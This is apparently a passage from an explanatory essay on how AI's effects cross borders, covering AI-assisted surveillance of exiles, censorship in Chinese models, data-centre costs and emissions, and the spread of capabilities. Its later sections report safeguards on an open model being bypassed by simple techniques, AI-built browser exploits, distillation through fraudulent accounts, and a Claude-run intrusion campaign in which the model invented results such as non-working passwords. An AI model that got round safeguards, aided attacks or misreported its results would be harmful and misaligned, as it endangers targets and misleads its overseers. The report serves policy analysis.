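AI reduces the staff needed for this surveillance. Anthropic found that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia and members of the Tibetan administration in exile. A local state security bureau in China profiled activists overseas and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition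 and diaspora accounts. According to Klein, AI has made this work cheaper but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance can still reach exiles who were once too obscure to be worth an analyst's time.

Canada can prosecute a foreign agent who threatens someone in Vancouver, and its police can protect a march, but it cannot stop an office in China from reading public posts. Exiles can avoid some of this monitoring by going silent, which is what the government that drove them out wants.

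Canada also cannot protect an exile's parents in China. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, told Canada's refugee board in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (2026) that threats against relatives in China are a specific feature of how the Chinese government monitors its diaspora. Anthropic found that the user behind a separate operation, aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, had singled out people with family in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. A threat against relatives works because security agencies can find and reach them. Even surveillance that covers only people in Xinjiang can therefore be used to control someone who left years ago.

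*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), a commentary by three Citizen Lab researchers, analyses Anthropic's cases. According to a Chinese-language summary of the commentary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the cases show only what one company could detect over a short period, and nothing in them proves that the monitoring led to physical attacks. But monitoring can do harm without an attack. In earlier interviews, people who had faced such threats described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up activism.

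The same commentary recommends that AI companies warn the communities under surveillance. Google and Apple already alert their own users to state-backed attacks, but this is harder for an AI company, because a dissident profiled using Claude may never have used it.

Host countries sometimes give in to foreign pressure that they could resist. In August 2026 a human rights conference in Buenos Aires lost its venue days before it opened. According to Pousadela (2026), in *Transnational Repression*, the city legislature cancelled the booking after the Chinese ambassador complained to the Argentine government about Uyghur speakers. The conference took place anyway. The legislature could have refused, perhaps with some diplomatic consequences, but the Uyghur speakers had no such choice. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026) adds that democratic host states increasingly use their own asylum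 and immigration systems in ways that help governments pursue people abroad.

### Censorship inside a model

Censorship can spread abroad through the models that a country's companies build. AI services in China must register with the government's internet regulator before public launch, and 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time, and the others no more than 3%. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

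*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many answers that left out critical material or replaced it with the government's framing. Users may not notice these changes, whereas they can see from a refusal that something is missing. Running the model on one's own computer avoids the filter on the company's website, but not the censorship that comes from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model censored its answers in several languages, and smaller models trained on those answers picked up the same behaviour.

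Models from other countries also omit information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each company's home audience. This probably limits the effect abroad. A Brazilian who asks a Chinese model about Brazilian politics should encounter less censorship than one who asks it about Taiwan.

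A government can block a foreign AI service or keep it out of public offices, but this becomes harder as local companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Citizens can avoid a model more easily than they can avoid police cameras, because they can switch to a different one. However, they first need to know which model they are using, and a bank's customers rarely know which one runs its chatbot.

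Avoiding Chinese models would not remove the influence entirely. When censors delete criticism from the Chinese-language internet, models trained on Chinese text anywhere learn from what is left. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this in every model it tested, and warns that information control meant for people in China can reach Chinese speakers abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that a paper in *Nature* traced Chinese state propaganda into a public training dataset, but that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. Developers can add other sources, but they cannot easily tell what the censors removed, and ordinary users in Taipei or Toronto can do little to avoid this part of the effect.

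### Rights that do not depend on borders

A government could build its own surveillance system and use it to find and imprison its critics, while selling it to nobody, ignoring exiles and keeping its models at home. Every effect would stay within its borders, so on the argument from externalities no foreigner would have grounds for complaint.

Defenders of human rights think this gets the question wrong. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the UN in 1948, lists privacy and freedom of expression among the rights of every person, whatever their government. An imprisoned journalist's complaint rests on what the government did to her, and it would be no stronger if her arrest had also lowered share prices in a neighboring country. A foreigner can take her side without claiming to be a victim. Beraja and colleagues describe rights lost through trade in surveillance AI as possible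 "negative global externalities". That term fits an exported system, because the exporter's decision affects people in another country, but the journalist suffers the same wrong if her own government built the system.

Surveillance and censorship also weaken the usual defence of national choice, which is that a people has the right to decide its own affairs. People who cannot protest or criticise the government have little part in deciding. Mill opposed forcing the Mormons to give up polygamy partly because dissatisfied members could leave and nobody who suffered had asked for outside help. Surveillance undermines both conditions, because leaving is less of an escape if the government threatens exiles' families, and asking for help is dangerous if it reads private messages.

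Non-interventionists can accept that these rights exist and still deny that foreign governments should enforce them. Foreigners often misjudge what a population wants, and some residents welcome cameras because they fear crime more than the police. Powerful states also tend to notice abuses by their rivals before those of their friends, and mature democracies buy plenty of surveillance AI themselves. Sanctions can impoverish the people they are supposed to help and make it easier for a government to call its critics foreign agents. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that outsiders should normally presume that a government fits its people, except in extreme cases such as massacre and enslavement. Most surveillance can be terrible without being that extreme.

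Walzer's presumption is least convincing in countries where surveillance has silenced people, because their silence is little evidence of what they think. The other objections still count heavily against force and broad sanctions, but they are much weaker against milder responses. A foreign government can criticise the arrests, give the journalist asylum if she escapes, and forbid its companies to supply the police. Pundyk and colleagues base their advice to AI companies on UN principles under which businesses should address the human rights harms they are involved in. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account in Mali, it was deciding what its own product could be used for. Forcing the Malian government to switch the platform off would need a far stronger justification.

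## Data centres: local costs, world markets and emissions

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Unlike software, data centres stay in the country where they are built, and they need land, water and a great deal of electricity from the surrounding area. They also need chips and power equipment from factories in other countries, and many get their electricity from power stations that burn coal or gas.

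Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The 2025 figure was about 1.7% of the world's electricity consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives as 28,600 TWh. The share is much larger in some places. The IEA also expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030.

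### Bills, water and noise

A one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh of electricity, nearly 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 American states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. If expected demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, so existing customers pay more as well as new ones. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $325 for the year starting in June 2028, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and it would have risen further without a temporary cap.

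PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction. Spread evenly over the 21.5 gigawatts of data-centre demand in PJM's forecast, that is roughly $290 million a year per gigawatt. The data centres pay part of this themselves. As Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) explains, utility customers across PJM's territory pay the rest. The Ohio site can therefore raise bills in New Jersey, but not in Kenya.

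Data centres are only one reason power in PJM has become more expensive. In the first half of 2026 the wholesale cost was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, 50% more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the $114.50 to data centres' effect on capacity payments. Even if none of that $11.11 had been part of the cost a year earlier, it would explain less than a third of the increase. But the estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of the energy itself.

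More demand can also lower bills where power stations and lines have room to spare, because a steady new customer helps to pay for them. The IEA compares the grid with an airline, which can charge less per ticket if it reliably fills its planes. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) found that growth in demand between 2019 and 2024 did not necessarily go with higher prices. Data centres are harder to accommodate than most customers because they arrive quickly and often reserve more power than they use at first.

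Governments can deal with these costs because the people who pay them and the companies that build data centres are under the same authorities. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio's utility regulator makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centres so they would pay for their own capacity. States also want the tax revenue a large site can bring, although Ohio and Utah have moved to limit the tax breaks they offer to attract one.

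The effects of water use are usually local too. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many sites remove that heat by evaporating water. Each litre that evaporates carries away roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. If the Ohio site removed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, as much as 240,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. Sealed cooling systems need far less water but usually more electricity.

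Residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, protested against the industry's water use in February 2026, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Singapore takes water from the Johor River under a 1962 agreement, so heavy use upstream could affect Singapore too. Most data centres do not share a river with a neighbouring country. Noise from cooling fans and backup generators crosses borders even more rarely, because it fades within a few kilometres.

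### Memory chips and cheap phones

The Ohio site and a cheap phone in Nairobi both need DRAM chips, the short-term memory that holds whatever a device is working on. AI processors use a faster, stacked version, but the ordinary servers that run AI agents use the same standard chips as personal computers. A few manufacturers make both kinds.

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more memory, according to figures from the research company Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per gigabyte therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. The price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

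Counterpoint attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres. Shipments of phones and computers fell by about 20%, which supports this explanation because the extra demand cannot have come from those devices. The fall does not show exactly how much of the extra demand came from AI, since buyers who fear a shortage also rush to secure supplies.

Buyers of the cheapest phones are the most exposed to rising memory prices. In early 2026, memory made up more than 64% of the component cost of phones priced below $99, according to Omdia research reported in *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Manufacturers cannot absorb a large increase in the price of a part that makes up so much of the total, so many stop making the phone. Worldwide shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record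 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026).

In Africa, shipments of phones under $100 fell by 34% in the same quarter, or almost 3 million devices, according to Omdia figures in Cyprus Mail's *Africa’s smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026). The average phone cost $202, $41 more than a year earlier. Total shipments fell by 26% in Egypt and 15% in Kenya but rose by 17% in South Africa, where buyers had more money. In the third quarter, Africa's shipments fell by 40%, to 13.7 million. XOL Africa's *Africa’s smartphone shipments plunge 40% as affordability crisis deepens* (2026) attributes the fall to weaker currencies and lower purchasing power as well as component costs, so AI did not cause all of it.

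The loss to phone buyers is a pecuniary externality, and some of it is a gain for memory makers. Samsung made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter. But a family in Kenya that goes without its first smartphone may also go without the internet. Kenya's government could cut its taxes on phones, but it cannot control the world price of the memory in them. High memory prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and IDC expects supply to stabilise in 2028.

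### Turbines for other countries' power stations

If the Ohio site has to wait years for a grid connection, its owner may build a gas power station next door. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply of this kind takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand, which would be 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts here. The turbines come from a few manufacturers with long queues. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

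The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price (Utility Dive, 2026). A country building a one-gigawatt gas plant would then pay about $600 million for turbines that cost about $200 million in 2019.

*Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges* (Reynolds, 2025) found that turbine backlogs were adding to regulatory and financial problems that had already delayed gas plants in Vietnam and the Philippines. AI is only one cause of the shortage. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, but Kauf links only part of them to data centres and the rest to a general growth in electricity demand. The shortage could raise or lower emissions, since a country that cannot get turbines may keep its old coal plants running or build solar farms instead.

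### Carbon dioxide from one site

The carbon dioxide (CO2) from the site's electricity depends on how the grid generates that electricity. The low and high intensities in the table below are assumptions. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Dividing that by the roughly 415 TWh they used in 2024 gives the middle intensity, about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour.

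| Where the electricity comes from | CO2 per kilowatt-hour | CO2 from 8.76 TWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly nuclear and hydroelectric plants | 50 grams | 0.4 million tonnes |
| The average mix for data centres | 430 grams | 3.8 million tonnes |
| Mostly coal | 700 grams | 6.1 million tonnes |

The choice of host can change the emissions by a factor of 14, but it does not change who is exposed to them, because CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere. If each tonne does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the world's population, the Ohio site would do about $380 million of damage a year with the average mix. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, would bear about $15 million of this and foreigners $365 million. By contrast, the roughly $290 million that the site adds to capacity charges would fall entirely on PJM's customers. Published estimates of the damage per tonne vary widely,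 and the real damage is uneven, since hot and poor countries tend to suffer more.

No country can keep out the CO2 from a data centre, though a single site emits little of the world's total. With the average power mix, the Ohio site's emissions come to about one nine-thousandth of the 35 billion tonnes that the world emits each year from burning fuel. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Whether a site runs AI or makes steel, foreigners have the same reason to object to a given amount of CO2.

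The low figure in the table may be too low for a country that shares a grid with its neighbours. If a site in France uses nuclear electricity that would otherwise have gone to Germany, German gas plants may burn more fuel to fill the gap. German electricity prices may also rise, so the effect on bills stays within the grid but not always within the country.

### Mining and discarded hardware

Mines and scrapyards cause some of the physical harm in countries that may never host a data centre. Chips, cables and power equipment contain copper and many rarer metals. The IEA notes that some inputs for power equipment come from a few producers, notably China. Pollution from a mine mostly harms people nearby, and their own government decides whether to license the mine. The country can therefore refuse this effect, but villagers downstream may have no more say than people watched by an imported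 surveillance camera.

A one-gigawatt data centre would produce up to roughly 2,300 tonnes of scrap equipment a year, a tiny part of the tens of millions of tonnes of electronics that people discard worldwide. This estimate assumes that each cabinet of servers draws 130 kilowatts, weighs 1.5 tonnes and is replaced every five years. At that power draw, the site could hold about 7,700 cabinets, or 11,500 tonnes of equipment. Under the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, exporters need the receiving country's consent before they ship such scrap. Smugglers get around this by labelling broken equipment as second-hand goods.

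### Whose emissions are they?

Most statistics cover data centres as a whole, including the ones that store email and stream films. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, but many data centres do both AI and other work. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine whose results later become training data for an AI model. Metering the search engine's electricity use doesn't show how much of it to count as AI.

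Deciding which country is responsible for the emissions is also hard. When a student in Kenya asks a question of an American model that runs in Ohio on Korean memory, national inventories count the CO2 from the electricity as American, because the fuel was burned there. A country that used AI heavily but refused to host data centres would report almost none of these emissions. Refusing would keep out the noise and the higher bills, but might only move the emissions elsewhere, and increase them if the new host burned more coal. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centres' electricity or water could similarly push computing abroad.

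Technology companies buy more renewable electricity under long-term contracts than any other industry, according to Kauf. Yet Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft have reported large increases in emissions as they built data centres. A contract with a solar farm reduces emissions if the farm would not have been built without it, but at night the data centre still draws on whatever power plants are running.

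### Could AI cut emissions elsewhere?

AI can also save energy, for example by helping a factory waste less heat or a grid operator carry more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That is around 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. If those savings replaced fossil fuels, the benefit would reach people in every country, as the harm from emissions does, whether or not they had paid for the savings.

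The estimate assumes that companies and governments overcome the barriers to using AI in this way. Energy companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier is a lack of digital skills, and Eco-Business reports that these uses are spreading more slowly than AI's demand for energy is growing. The IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which could cancel most or all of the saving.

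Emissions savings elsewhere in the economy also do not automatically offset the emissions of a particular data centre. Software that makes a factory more efficient may need little computing, while a data centre that generates video can use a great deal and save nothing. A government that wants to count such savings against its data centres' emissions would have to show that the savings depend on those data centres.

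## How AI capabilities spread to other countries

AI models are easy to move between countries, unlike the data centres where companies train them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights (trained parameters) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of the processors called GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Anyone who obtains a copy therefore avoids nearly all the cost of making it.

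Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use a given level of AI from those who first had it to others. Foreigners can copy a model, read about the methods behind it, hire the people who developed those methods, pay to use the model, train their own model on its answers, or wait until they can afford to build one as good.

### Research papers and researchers

In June 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. The researchers' employer usually decides whether to publish. People abroad can read a paper the day it appears, but they still need engineers, data and chips to use it.

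Companies now keep many of their best methods secret. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that advances in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

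An employee who leaves knows which ideas worked and which failed, and can save a new employer months of experiments. Companies can offer high pay to keep such people and sue those who take documents, but California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers, who may then work for a rival country's developer. Closing both routes would force rivals to repeat work others had already done, but it would not stop anyone with enough money and chips, and it would cut off universities at home.

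### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can have the capability within hours, and the developer cannot take it back. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model where nobody can monitor them, as explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. A government can forbid its own developers to publish weights, but not developers in other countries.

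Developers have commercial reasons to give models away. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines. Chinese developers particularly need this extra capacity because the United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022, and open-weight models became central to Chinese AI soon afterwards (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

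Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

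How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the test measures. On a general index from the research group Epoch AI, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind. AISI's cyber tests showed a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open model whose weights came out in November, roughly matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks.

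The shortest of these lags probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

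### American companies on Chinese models

Capabilities also spread to the country that leads in AI. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). According to Slashdot, Cursor built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi, and the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the startup Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs.

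Price explains much of this. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A long simulated attack run by AISI cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Companies outside the United States have also chosen cheaper models. The head of the German company Siemens saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train the company's own, The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports. According to a summary by longform.social, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

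The House chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A government can do this, so dependence on foreign models is an effect it can refuse. But the chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, so refusing gets harder the longer a government waits.

### Paid access and distillation

When a developer sells access to a model over the internet, customers abroad can use it on the day of launch, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor use, refuse requests, and block a person or a whole country. A block immediately stops customers who follow the rules, but others can open accounts under false names or buy through a reseller.

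Customers can also send a stronger model a large number of questions and train their own model to give similar answers, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT using about 3% of the computing that BERT had needed. A rival that sees only a commercial model's text would probably save less computing, because DistilBERT's makers could also see the probability BERT gave each possible word.

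In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A US House committee had earlier called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In an April 2026 investigation, the House Select Committee on China concluded that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western chips, chipmaking equipment and capabilities taken from American companies. Because this conclusion covers all three together, it does not show how much distillation alone contributed.

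Developers can slow distillation by checking who their customers are, limiting how many queries each can send and hiding the model's reasoning. They cannot prevent it entirely while they sell the model's answers, because honest customers receive the same kind of text that others use to copy the model.

### Theft

A spy who steals a model's weights gets everything an open release would provide, and the developer may not know. Preventing theft is mostly up to the developer's security staff, although governments can help catch thieves. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He took documents about hardware and software, not the weights of a frontier model, so they could speed up a rival's work but not replace it.

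Better security matters most for models that a company has decided not to release, since theft is then the only quick way to obtain them. If a copy leaks, nobody can be sure of getting it back. Barnett points out that even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove this to other governments.

### Waiting for the price to fall

A rival that copies nothing can still reach the same capability later, because better methods and cheaper chips lower the price every year. If reaching a fixed capability costs C now and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C/rᵗ after t years. A developer with budget b can afford it once C/rᵗ has fallen to b, which gives the delay:

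t = ln(C/b) / ln(r)

If C is $100 million, b is $1 million and r is 3, the delay is 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years. If r is 10, the delay is 2 years. The table gives the delay for other budgets when the leader spent $100 million.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Budget of $10 million | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
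| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Older examples support an r of 3 to 4. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, which are also between 3 and 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a wider range of 2 to 6.

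Some recent estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10, but its individual results ran from 2 to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 60 by tracking the least computing any model had needed to reach a given score. Barnett also works at MIRI.

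These later estimates measure computing rather than money. Chips also provide about 1.3 times more computing per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An r of 3 for computing therefore becomes about 3.9 for cost, which shortens the 4.2 years to 3.4. A value near 10 now looks like a better central guess than 3, though the exact number is not reliable.

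Developers with very small budgets may have to wait longer than the formula predicts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured improvement comes from a few methods whose savings grow with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed. However, its experiments used far less computing than frontier models do, so its results for larger scales are extrapolated. The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

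The formula gives delays that are too long for the large Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With a tenth of the leader's budget and an r of 10, a follower should catch up after a year. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and the formula would need an r of about 70 to give that delay. Total spending is only a rough guide to the cost of training one model, because companies also use computers to serve customers. Still, the difference suggests that papers, distillation and other borrowing have saved the followers several months.

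### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where the same budget buys more performance. Suppose r, the factor by which costs fall each year, is 10, and a leader spends $100 million on each model it trains. After two years, a developer with $1 million can build what the leader built at the start, while the leader can spend another $100 million on a model that would have cost $10 billion two years earlier. Leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

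A country can keep its lead in AI indefinitely even if other countries eventually gain each capability it develops. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better models can improve little on that task and other countries catch up.

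For people worried about misuse, how capable the follower's models are matters more than how far they trail the leader's. If a model can break into a hospital's network, the existence of a better model in California doesn't make the hospital safer unless someone uses that model to protect it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but doubt this would work where attack is much easier than defence.

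### Cyberattacks from abroad

Attackers have already used AI across borders. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets around the world and broken into a few. Claude carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. But Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that did not work.

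Both cases involved paid access, so Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts. Developers of open models cannot see what people do when they run the weights on their own computers. Published cases are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers use open models.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but others have found similar weaknesses. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. From these it built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

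Simulated targets are easier to attack than real ones. AISI's test network "The Last Ones", for example, has no defenders watching for intruders. Breaking into it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 completed only some of them.

Even if Canada banned GLM-5.3 from every Canadian office, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a Canadian hospital. Canada cannot refuse this effect of a decision made in China, although Canadian companies are free to decline the cheap tool that the same release offers them. The hospital may also have nobody to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that the law has not settled when a foreign developer is liable for what others do with its model. The attacker bears most of the blame, but a developer who publishes weights without working safeguards has made the attack easier and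 more likely.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training to make such weapons. Such people would need more than knowledge of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and models have improved greatly since.

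Safeguards on closed models lose much of their value once an open model is as capable. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defending against biological threats is also slower than fixing software, because a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a software company can send a fix to millions of users overnight. An outbreak would cross borders, so even a small increase in the probability of one gives people in other countries a reason to care who can obtain these models.

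### Benefits that spread

The same routes also bring benefits to people who paid nothing towards developing the technology. Google DeepMind, based in London, published the code of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and helped to build a free database of more than 200 million predictions. A biologist in Nairobi can look up the predicted shape of a protein from a local parasite without spending months on experiments or owning a large computer. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, for work such as reading the literature, writing and coding.

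Open weights are especially useful where no company expects a profit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data abroad. Users can also keep using an open model if its developer raises prices, changes the product or goes out of business.

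These benefits do not limit anyone's freedom as an attack does, because foreigners can decline them. But they are a reason against secrecy, since a government that keeps a model from foreign attackers usually keeps it from foreign doctors too. The doctors had no say in that decision, just as the hospital had no say in the release of GLM-5.3.

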